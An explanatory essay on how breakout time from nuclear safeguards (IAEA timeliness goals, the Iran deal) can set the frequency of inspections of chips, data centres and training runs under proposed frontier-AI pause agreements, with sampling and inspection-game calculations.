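# Breakout time and the frequency of inspections and audits for frontier AI

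## Breakout time and inspection frequency in nuclear safeguards

Breakout time is the time an actor needs to go from permitted capabilities and resources to a prohibited or dangerous capability, counted from the first forbidden step. The term comes from nuclear non-proliferation, where the actor is a state, the permitted resources are uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them, and the prohibited capability is a nuclear weapon. Proposals to restrict frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) apply the idea to chips, data centres and trained models.

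Breakout time affects how often inspectors need to visit. Suppose a forbidden capability takes six months to build and inspectors come once a year. A builder who starts the day after they leave will finish about six months before they return. The next inspection may well uncover what happened, but too late to prevent it. Even a builder who starts on a random date has an even chance of finishing between two visits. Setting an inspection schedule therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate breakout time well enough.

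### The terms

The prohibited capability is what an agreement or rule forbids, either a level of ability or the activity expected to produce it. The permitted ceiling is the most the rules allow, whether in kilograms of uranium or number of chips. The inspection interval is the time between consecutive inspections or audits.

Inspectors rarely know on the spot what they have found, and governments rarely act the same day. Analysis time runs from collecting the evidence to concluding that a breach occurred. Response time runs from that conclusion to an action that stops or offsets the breach. What remains of the breakout time is the detection window:

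detection window = breakout time − analysis time − response time

An inspection must catch the breach within this window, so if the violator knows the schedule, inspections can be no further apart than the length of the window. As a hypothetical example, if breakout takes six months, analysing samples takes one month and governments need two months to agree on a response, the window is three months. Quarterly inspections would then be just frequent enough, while yearly inspections would catch only one in four breaches in time, if breaches began at random dates. If analysis and response together took six months, there would be no window, and no inspection schedule would help. The parties would then have to respond faster or lower the permitted ceiling so that breakout takes longer.

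A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Post-training means further training or added tools that raise a model's abilities after its main training run. A developer could reach a prohibited capability through a large new training run or by post-training a model it already has, and the breakout times of these two routes may differ greatly.

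### From kilograms to a calendar

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. It accepted this task for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970 (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). The agency's inspections and accounting rules are called safeguards. Their formal objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, but for some years neither phrase was defined numerically. An advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers in 1977. Cochran (2005) writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

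The derivation starts with the significant quantity, which the current *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device cannot be excluded. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

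Conversion time is the time required to turn a given form of material into the metal components of a weapon. The IAEA (2014) explained in a report to its Board of Governors that analysts estimate it by listing the steps a diverter would have to take and assessing how long each would last. One path in that report starts with uranium from a declared conversion plant. The state secretly makes the uranium into targets, irradiates them in a declared research reactor to produce plutonium, and separates the plutonium in a hidden facility. Inspectors can look for each step separately. The analysis covers only what is technically plausible, not what the state intends.

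Conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every conversion and manufacturing facility, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimate omits the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

The last step uses conversion time to set the timeliness goal, the IAEA's target for how soon it should detect the diversion of a given material. The glossary's 2001 edition says that detection time, the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, should correspond approximately to conversion time. The table combines quantities and conversion times from the current edition with timeliness goals that the IAEA listed in 2001, because the current edition does not list the goals beside its conversion times.

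| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

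The IAEA relates how often it inspects a facility to the timeliness goal for the material there, although a facility with very little material receives at most one routine inspection a year. The 2001 rules allow longer goals, and so less frequent inspections, where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. This makes sense because a state without hidden plants would need longer to convert the material it diverted.

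These goals concern abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity all at once. The IAEA checks separately for gradual diversion of small amounts by balancing all the material that entered, left and stayed in a facility over a longer period, usually a year.

### Goals longer than the conversion times

Two rows of the table look odd. A state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, yet the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a month. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, called this puzzling because he found the conversion time reasonable. As evidence, he used production and shipping dates from July 1945 to work out that Los Alamos must have finished the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. For compounds, he thought the upper figure of three weeks was too long.

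Cochran's second, more fundamental objection was that even immediate detection would leave too little time to respond, because agency staff must first write a report, the Board of Governors must consider it and the matter must then reach the United Nations Security Council. In the terms above, the detection window for plutonium metal is negative. The IAEA's rule matches detection time to conversion time and subtracts nothing for the response, so a goal that met the rule could still allow detection as late as the day the components were ready. Cochran recommended setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion range, but he did not think this would be enough. He wanted states without nuclear weapons to give up significant quantities of such material altogether, along with enrichment plants and the larger reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel.

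The IAEA's governing provisions suggest that it accepts goals that miss its own rule for reasons of cost and practicability. The standard safeguards agreement obliges the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic development or interfering unduly in the running of its plants. It also requires the agency to keep the number, intensity and duration of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. In 2014 the IAEA reminded its board that inspectors must also concentrate on the material closest to weapons use to keep the system cost-effective. These provisions make the gap understandable but do not quite justify it, because none of them yields the figure of one month. Cochran added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections below even the published goals.

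Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives figures on that shortfall in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, drawing on the agency's annual implementation reports. In 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, irradiated or not, at 85% of the facilities concerned. It partly met them at another 7%, meaning that inspectors had carried out the required activities in more than 70% of the intervals. By 2015 the agency's report contained no figures on goal attainment, which Heinonen criticised, so outsiders can no longer tell from it how closely inspections keep to schedule.

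Timely inspections can still miss a diversion if the measurements are too coarse. Cochran gives the example of a pilot reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so about 800 kg of plutonium passes through annually. The records of such plants are typically off by 0.5 to 1% of throughput, so a diversion of 4 to 8 kg a year, or up to one significant quantity, could be hidden within ordinary measurement error. Cochran thought a state could remove the same amount from a large commercial plant in about a month. More frequent inspections do little about this unless the instruments also improve.

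### The one-year target in the Iran deal

The IAEA takes a state's material as given and works out how soon inspectors should notice a diversion. For the nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015, American negotiators worked in the opposite direction. They started from the warning time they wanted, about a year, and worked out what equipment and material Iran could keep. Before the deal, American officials had estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months.

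Two limits did much to lengthen Iran's breakout time. For ten years, Iran was allowed to enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. For fifteen years, it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched up to 3.67%.

Cochran's older figures help to explain why the deal needed to limit both centrifuges and the uranium stockpile. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Cochran calculates that one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes 5,422 units if the plant starts from natural uranium, 1,769 if it starts from uranium already enriched to 4%, and only 894 if the operator also tolerates a great deal of waste. If each of the 5,060 centrifuges performs about one unit a year, which is roughly what analysts have assumed for Iran's oldest model, breakout from natural uranium takes nearly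 thirteen months. With a plentiful stock at 4%, it takes about four months, or two with wasteful operation, so a limit on centrifuges alone would not have kept breakout time at a year. But the four-month route needs 622 kg of uranium, and the 300 kg of gas allowed under the deal contains only about 200 kg.

The one-year figure counted the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It left out the time to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal, build the explosive parts and fit the weapon to a missile. It also assumed that the state would use known plants. Against secret ones, the deal relied on inspectors getting access by set deadlines and on the threat of restored sanctions. The figure stopped at enrichment because enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can watch, whereas a state can do the later work in small workshops that are much harder to find. The IAEA's analysis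 of possible paths similarly ends with material suitable for a weapon and does not cover building the weapon.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, so the estimate no longer held. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, by which point most of the separative work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium is done. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days to produce one bomb's worth of material, compared with about 12 months in 2018. A month later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that making an actual weapon would take several more months. The 12-day figure could easily have been mistaken for the time needed to build a bomb.

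### Where AI differs from uranium

AI has no agreed significant quantity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, but that threshold determines which developers have extra duties and is not an estimate of the minimum computation needed for a particular dangerous ability. Such an estimate would also go out of date quickly. Even the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends partly on the builder's skill. In the figures that Cochran cites, a 20-kiloton bomb takes about 6 kg with low technical capability and 3 kg with high capability. For this reason among others, he considered the IAEA's quantities for weapons-usable material too large by a factor of about eight. In AI, skill improves every year across the whole industry, and better algorithms produce more ability from the same number of operations.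 Analysts try to correct for this with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted upward for more efficient methods. Without such an adjustment, a fixed FLOP limit allows increasingly capable models as methods improve.

Nuclear accounting works because material taken from a store is missing from it, and an inspector who weighs what remains can discover the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory doesn't reveal the theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Whoever obtains the copy skips the main training run, so the remaining breakout time is however long post-training takes. Chips are a closer match to centrifuges than weights are to plutonium, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and few factories can make. However, they raise the same problem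 as hidden nuclear plants, since an actor may have undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres concealed from inspectors.

AI models can also help build their successors. A given enrichment plant works at much the same rate throughout a breakout, but an AI developer can use its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so the work may speed up during the breakout. As an illustration, if a project would take twelve months at its initial pace, but that pace doubled every four months, the project would finish in about six and a half months. An inspector who had timed a visit by the twelve-month estimate would arrive more than five months late.

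## The case for matching inspections to estimated breakout time

Every inspection schedule implies an assumption about breakout time, even if nobody has written it down. A regulator who audits AI developers once a year and means to stop breaches, rather than just record them, is assuming that a breach takes well over a year to complete. The main argument for starting from an estimate is that it makes this assumption explicit. Engineers can then dispute the figure, and if they revise it, the inspectorate can adjust its schedule.

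Inspections scheduled without an estimate of breakout time may be too infrequent to catch a breach in time. They may also be more frequent than necessary, so that data centres lose working time and their owners expose trade secrets for no gain in safety. An estimate also helps inspectors divide their time between sites, since an owner with 100,000 chips could complete a large training run far sooner than an owner with 100. The IAEA similarly visits stores of separated plutonium more often than stocks of low-enriched uranium.

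The argument for timely discovery is strong for breaches that nobody can undo, such as the spread of copies of a dangerous model's weights to many computers. Late discovery may still be useful if the prospect of it deters violators.

### Deriving the interval

Assume the worst case, in which the violator takes the first forbidden step just as the inspectors leave. The next inspection comes one interval later, the one after that two intervals later, and so on. If inspectors need k inspections to catch the breach with enough confidence, they collect the decisive evidence no later than k intervals after the start. Analysis and response follow, and the total must fit into the breakout time:

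k × inspection interval + analysis time + response time ≤ breakout time

The longest acceptable interval is therefore the detection window divided by k, or the whole window if a single inspection is certain to find the breach.

The required k depends on how likely each inspection is to catch an ongoing breach. If each one does so with probability q, independently of the others, then all k miss the breach with probability (1 − q)^k, and at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

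As a hypothetical example, suppose breakout takes 180 days, analysis 30 and response 60, and each inspection catches a breach half the time. The detection window is 90 days, and the parties can choose between these schedules:

| Inspections within the window | Chance of catching the breach in time | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90 days |
| 2 | 75% | 45 days |
| 3 | 87.5% | 30 days |
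| 4 | 94% | 22.5 days |
| 5 | 97% | 18 days |

If the parties want at least 90% confidence, they need four inspections in the window, so visits can be at most 22.5 days apart. Analysis takes 30 days, so inspectors would collect a second batch of evidence before the analysis of the first was finished. This overlap is awkward for the laboratory, but the rule still holds because only the analysis of the decisive batch delays the response.

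In this example, faster responses or more reliable inspections would allow longer intervals between visits. If governments could respond in 30 days instead of 60, the window would grow to 120 days and the interval to 30. If responses still took 60 days but each inspection caught a breach 75% of the time, two inspections would give the same 94% chance of detection, and visits could be 45 days apart. But if breakout took 120 days rather than 180, the interval would fall to 7.5 days. Cutting breakout time by one third reduces the interval by two thirds because analysis and response still take 90 days. The rule is therefore quite sensitive to errors in the estimated breakout time, and a cautious inspectorate would use the low end of the plausible range, as Cochran recommended for nuclear material.

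The weakest assumption is that each inspection has an independent chance of catching a breach. If inspectors miss half of all breaches because they happen to check the wrong machines, they have another chance on the next visit. But if they miss half because half of all violators work in undeclared data centres, those violators escape every visit to known sites, and four inspections are no better than one.

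### What one inspection can find

An inspector who walks through a data centre learns little from looking at it, because developers use the same chips for permitted and forbidden training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that would make the chips themselves carry evidence. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that is practically unique to those weights. It would store the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The owner would keep a training transcript for every model, listing the data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm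 that the owner had not resold it and presented another. They would also read the stored hashes and look for signs of physical tampering.

For each hash, the owner would have to provide the transcript that accounts for it. The two sides would rerun parts of the training on a computer cluster that both trust, to confirm that the transcript leads to the recorded weights. Inspectors could then establish how much computation the run used, or how the finished model performs on a test, without seeing the weights or the data.

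Under this scheme, inspectors can detect past training runs. The hashes stay on the chip after training ends, so a violator gains nothing by switching to innocent work shortly before a visit. This makes each inspection more likely to find a violation, but the run it uncovers may have finished weeks earlier.

Shavit's system was still a design, with open problems. There was no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to exempt some chips from the logging. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and no one had shown that owners could not forge transcripts. The sampling figures below therefore describe what inspectors could achieve if these problems were solved.

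### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip, because one chip with an incriminating hash is enough. If a share f of the chips took part in the forbidden run, a randomly chosen chip is innocent with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all innocent with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips took part, inspectors need to examine 230 for a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% took part, they need about 2,300. For a given fraction, the size of the stock doesn't matter, so at 1%, 230 chips are enough whether the owner has 10,000 chips or 10 million. Shavit's own formula adds an allowance for chips that took part but happen to hold no evidence. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% would have saved none after a month.

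Shavit aimed for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. In one of his cases, the owner of 100,000 H100s, chipmaker Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, secretly trains a model with about 10^25 FLOP. If the run is spread over a year, it occupies only 314 chips, and inspectors would have to examine 771 chips during that year to have a 90% chance of catching it.

That is about 63 chips a month. Each monthly sample has roughly a 17% chance of finding the run, so it takes twelve visits to reach 90%, and k in the timing rule is 12. To reach the same confidence in three months, inspectors would have to examine the 771 chips in that time, or about 257 a month. Even this assumes that early snapshots count as evidence. In Shavit's scheme they don't, because a run is legal until it passes the limit, and he guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. He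 suggests that inspectors who want to catch a run before it finishes should set the alarm threshold at a fraction of the limit and sample continually.

The owner could also vary how many chips the run uses and for how long. Shavit shows that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and that using more chips for less time raises it. This is reassuring if the aim is to discover the run eventually, but less so if the aim is to intervene. By his figures, all 100,000 chips at full speed would finish the same run in a little over a day. The next monthly sample of 63 chips would almost certainly reveal it, but possibly four weeks late, and no realistic schedule of visits could do better. Against an owner with that many chips, the only remedies are to watch the chips constantly or to limit how much forbidden work they can do at once.

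The inspection workload looks manageable for large runs. Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, some of which are used for a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

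A second estimate assumes a far larger stock of chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calculated that inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. He assumed that a violation would use 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, hidden among 2.5 billion, a figure he chose to be very high compared with production at the time. A smaller violation is harder to find, so it requires a larger sample.

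Baker concluded that AI inspections would probably cost less than ten times as much as nuclear ones. For comparison, he estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories, plus 25,000 seals. He warned that his approximations were extremely rough and that nobody should treat them as robust predictions.

His range assumes one round of sampling a year, which would be too slow for the 180-day example. A violator that does the same work in 180 days needs twice as many chips. To have a 50% chance of catching the breach on each visit, inspectors must sample about 8,700 to 87,000 chips. With a visit every 22.5 days, that is 140,000 to 1.4 million chips a year, or 140 to 1,400 inspectors at Shavit's rate. Inspecting often enough to catch the breach in time therefore multiplies Baker's figure by about two and a half, which is a substantial increase but hardly makes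 the approach impossible.

Baker also recommends that inspections often come at short notice and at random times, because a predictable visit gives a violator time to remove evidence. This fits the timing rule if the parties treat the 22.5 days as the longest permitted gap between inspections.

### Fixing the breakout time instead

The parties can also use the timing rule in the other direction, as the Iran deal did. If inspectors cannot come every three weeks, the parties can choose an interval they can sustain and then make sure that breakout takes long enough. If visits are quarterly and the rest of the example is unchanged, four inspections take 360 days, and analysis and response bring the total to 450. The rules would then have to keep every developer at least 15 months away from the prohibited capability, which they could do by lowering the permitted ceiling on models, chips or both.

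A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause, modeled on the Iran deal, sets a target breakout time of at least two to three years. The pause would prohibit AI that can develop its own successors without human help and AI that can help people carry out biological attacks. It would allow AI development only up to the point where a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach either capability.

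Allowing development right up to the edge of a dangerous capability could leave too little time to catch someone who continues. AI speeds up its own development, so the last fifth of the way to that capability may take less time than the fifth before it. Even a model that is 80% of the way there could be too close, though harmless in itself. Freezing development at the leading company's current level carries the same risk, because that level may not be far enough from the dangerous one.

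The two to three years include a large margin for error. The proposal's actual goal is one year, but it aims higher because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If a three-year estimate is three times too long, the actual breakout time is one year. The same error in a one-year estimate leaves four months, and with the analysis and response times in the example, inspectors would then have to visit about once a week.

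The ceiling could also move down. If someone leaked a training method that made everyone's chips 20% more productive, the authority in charge of the pause could order developers to delete the strongest permitted models and return to the previous generation. If someone published the weights of a model above the ceiling, nobody could recall them, but the authority could cut the number of chips any one organisation may hold.

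This second remedy works because breakout time depends on both the starting model and the hardware. A pause that permits a stronger model with N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model with 2N. Governments could therefore put the tighter limit on whichever they would miss less. The two-to-one ratio is hypothetical, though. Halving the chips doubles the breakout time only if computation is the violator's main constraint, and it has much less effect if the violator mainly lacks a good idea.

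### Ceilings in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility.

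Scher and colleagues estimate how long training would take on chips outside the declared facilities, assuming a realistic but optimistic speed. A cluster of 16 H100s, the cap for unmonitored clusters, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the main training limit. They do not calculate a breakout time to superintelligence or derive an inspection interval. They set the ceilings below the level at which they expect danger, call many of their numbers guesses, and say they would rather limit capabilities directly if anyone could predict them before training.

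A violator could reach the post-training limit much sooner. At the same speed, 16 H100s would perform 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, and the violator could start from a powerful model whose weights are already public. This isn't a breakout time in the full sense, because passing the limit doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous capability. Still, the cap on small clusters seems to protect the post-training limit much less than the other limit.

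For declared facilities, the draft relies on continuous on-site verification instead of periodic visits. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying AI chips and closing the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They accepted that this would lengthen breakout time but doubted it would be worthwhile, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. The September 2026 proposal relies more on a long breakout time and less on quick detection. The timing rule allows either approach, as long as the sum fits within the breakout time.

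One clause would let the governing council limit annual chip production, so that no country stockpiles enough chips to develop superintelligence soon after withdrawing. Another would require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice. During that year, the state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision.

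If the state complies, it leaves with a very long breakout time. If it keeps its chips, the others have a year to respond only if it waits out the notice period before starting forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Their draft therefore permits the remaining parties to take protective action, which may include cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

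Better algorithms would quickly make these ceilings less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the breakout time in the 180-day example depended on computation alone, it would drop to 60 days after one year. Analysis and response already take 90 days, so no inspection schedule would work. The draft would therefore restrict research into better algorithms and let the head of the agreement's technical body lower the ceilings immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it within thirty days.

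### What the approach costs

Critics can fairly call the target arbitrary. The one-year minimum in the September 2026 proposal rests partly on the observation that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. This is a weak reason, since leaders can meet sooner in a crisis, and the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours. The reply is that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that it is safer to err on the long side. A better reply is that the timing rule gives a minimum breakout time once the parties know how often they can inspect, how good the inspections are and how quickly they can respond. The parties then have to judge only how much safety margin to add.

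Deleting models is a more serious drawback. The September 2026 proposal rests on the view that AI that can develop its own successors is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a pause with a target breakout time of two to three years would have to start by undoing some progress. The proposal favours deleting at least the strongest models of that month, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Companies would lose products that cost enormous sums to train, and their customers would lose the services built on them.

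The protection they would get in return is uncertain. No inspector could be sure that every copy of the weights was gone, and a violator who had kept one would start from the old capability ceiling. Deletion also cannot set anyone back further than the best model whose weights are public. Supporters of the proposal can answer that a shorter breakout time would be worse than losing some models, and that governments that would rather keep the models can restrict chips more tightly instead. The second answer is more persuasive because chips are easier for inspectors to count than copies of weights, which they cannot reliably count at all.

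Lower ceilings would also mean losing the benefits of AI systems that could not be built, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They add that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. People could keep using existing models, however, and the technical body could grant exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

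Their main reply is that racing towards superintelligence would be worse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. Someone who accepts a figure anywhere near that will probably think the agreement is worth the forgone benefits, but someone who thinks the danger is remote will not. The timing rule can't settle that disagreement, because it only relates the ceiling to the schedule once the parties have agreed on what to prohibit.

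## The case for inspecting enough to deter cheating

The worked example in the previous section aimed to catch at least 90% of breaches in time. Inspections can also deter cheating, since someone who expects to lose by cheating will probably not start. Under the IAEA's governing rules, nuclear safeguards aim for both timely detection and deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

Deterrence may need far fewer inspections. Suppose a company would save $1 million by ignoring a rule but would pay $10 million if inspectors found out. Any chance of discovery above 10% makes compliance the cheaper choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to yearly audits. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given deficiency is then 32% in one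 audit and 69% over three. The work concludes that the detection rate within each audit matters more than the time between audits.

That is plausible for fines, which a regulator can collect years later. But a government that secretly built a prohibited AI might become too powerful for anyone to punish. In that case, the threat of punishment deters cheating only if inspectors would discover the breach within the detection window, so deterrence also depends on the timing of inspections.

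### When a violator would start

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules and carefully chooses when to do so. One of the earliest, by Melvin Dresher, dates from 1962. As *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods, while the violator keeps count of them. If the inspector has one inspection for two periods and always uses it in the first, the violator can cheat safely in the second.

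Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, studied a version in which the violator tries to stay undetected for as long as possible. A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and inspectors can make a few interim visits before then. A violator who knows the dates starts at the beginning of the year or just after a visit, because waiting longer would leave less time before the next inspection.

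If there is one interim visit and it never misses a violation, the best date is the middle of the year. If the inspectors came earlier, the violator would wait for them to leave and then have more than six months. If they came later, the violator would start in January. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the general result. With k interim visits, each of which misses a violation with probability β, the expected time to detection, as a share of the year, is

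1 / (1 + k(1 − β))

Three interim inspections that catch every violation reduce the longest expected delay before detection to three months. If each interim inspection misses half of all violations, that delay is 4.8 months, and the inspectors should come after 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 months. The last gap is the longest because the inspection at the end of the year catches every violation.

In this model, the inspectors can announce their dates in advance, and random dates would gain them nothing on average. Random timing helps if the violator cannot see the inspections and must choose a starting date at the beginning of the year. This might be the case with remote sensors. With one perfect inspection, random timing then cuts the expected time to detection from 6 months to about 4.4 (1/e of the year). Avenhaus and Krieger take this result from a 1982 model by Diamond.

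These models count every day of delay equally. A breakout time instead sets a deadline for detection, and random timing then helps even against a violator who observes every inspection. Suppose the detection window is three months and inspectors come every six months on announced dates. A violator who starts just after a visit is certain to succeed. If the visits come at random, still once every six months on average, there is a 39% chance that at least one falls within the next three months, so the violator will probably still succeed but can't be certain of it. Waiting doesn't improve the violator's chances, because past visits don't help predict the next one.

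Whether inspections deter a violator depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, assume that the violator gains a fixed amount for every day it goes undetected and faces a sanction when discovered. With two perfect interim visits a year and no false alarms, compliance is the better choice if the sanction is at least as large as the gain from four months of cheating. If each visit misses half of all violations, the sanction has to outweigh the gain from six months. The visit dates that minimise the time to detection also work for deterrence, so inspectors can plan visits without knowing the size of the gain or the sanction, though they then can't tell whether the plan will deter anyone.

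### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) applies deterrence to a pause in frontier AI. Two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop making AI more capable while they continue safety research. The set-up draws on Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to such a pause. Either country could break the agreement in secret, so Gan asks how much monitoring would make both prefer to keep it.

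In this model, the follower's breakout time is the time it needs to catch up to the level at which the leader has stopped. Gan starts with two figures from the AI Futures Project: the follower is about six months behind, but it would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader halted.

Catching up takes longer than the lead because the follower progresses in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, written a. It also learns from the leader, for example when the leader's methods become known, and this diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide but fades as the gap closes, until the follower has only its own research to rely on. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the catch-up time is

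T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The raw lead, G₀ / (a + δG₀), is the time the follower would need to catch up if it kept its initial speed. If catching up takes twice the raw lead, u is about 3.9, so diffusion provides about 80% of the follower's initial progress.

With a raw lead of six months, these values mean that diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month, while the follower's own research closes 3.4% of the original gap. After six months, 31% of the gap is left, and closing it takes another six months. Gan's full model also lets research speed up over time. In that version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the initial progress. This share is the value at which the model reproduces the two starting figures, and nobody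 has measured it.

### How much monitoring makes cheating unattractive

Gan gives each country a payoff for every combination of choices. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control is worth 4, and the countries share it equally unless one advances while the other waits. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for instance, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, and each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

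| What happens | Assumed risk of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances while the other waits | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused.

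Monitoring changes this by threatening to turn a secret advance into an open race. Gan assumes that, once a country cheats, conclusive findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. The chance of a finding within the detection window w, which Gan calls the response window, is 1 − e^(−mw). If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the violator gets 1.0. If not, the violator gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

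e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Solving for m gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

The number ξ measures the temptation to cheat. It rises as an unanswered breakout becomes more valuable compared with cooperation.

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time, and the average wait for a finding would be 31 months. This is enough to deter because a violator would give up a certain payoff of 2.5 for a gamble worth 2.5 on average. If heavier sanctions cut the violator's payoff after discovery from 1.0 to zero, a 22% chance of timely detection would be enough.

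The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27 × m. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The required rate of 0.032 is well below this limit.

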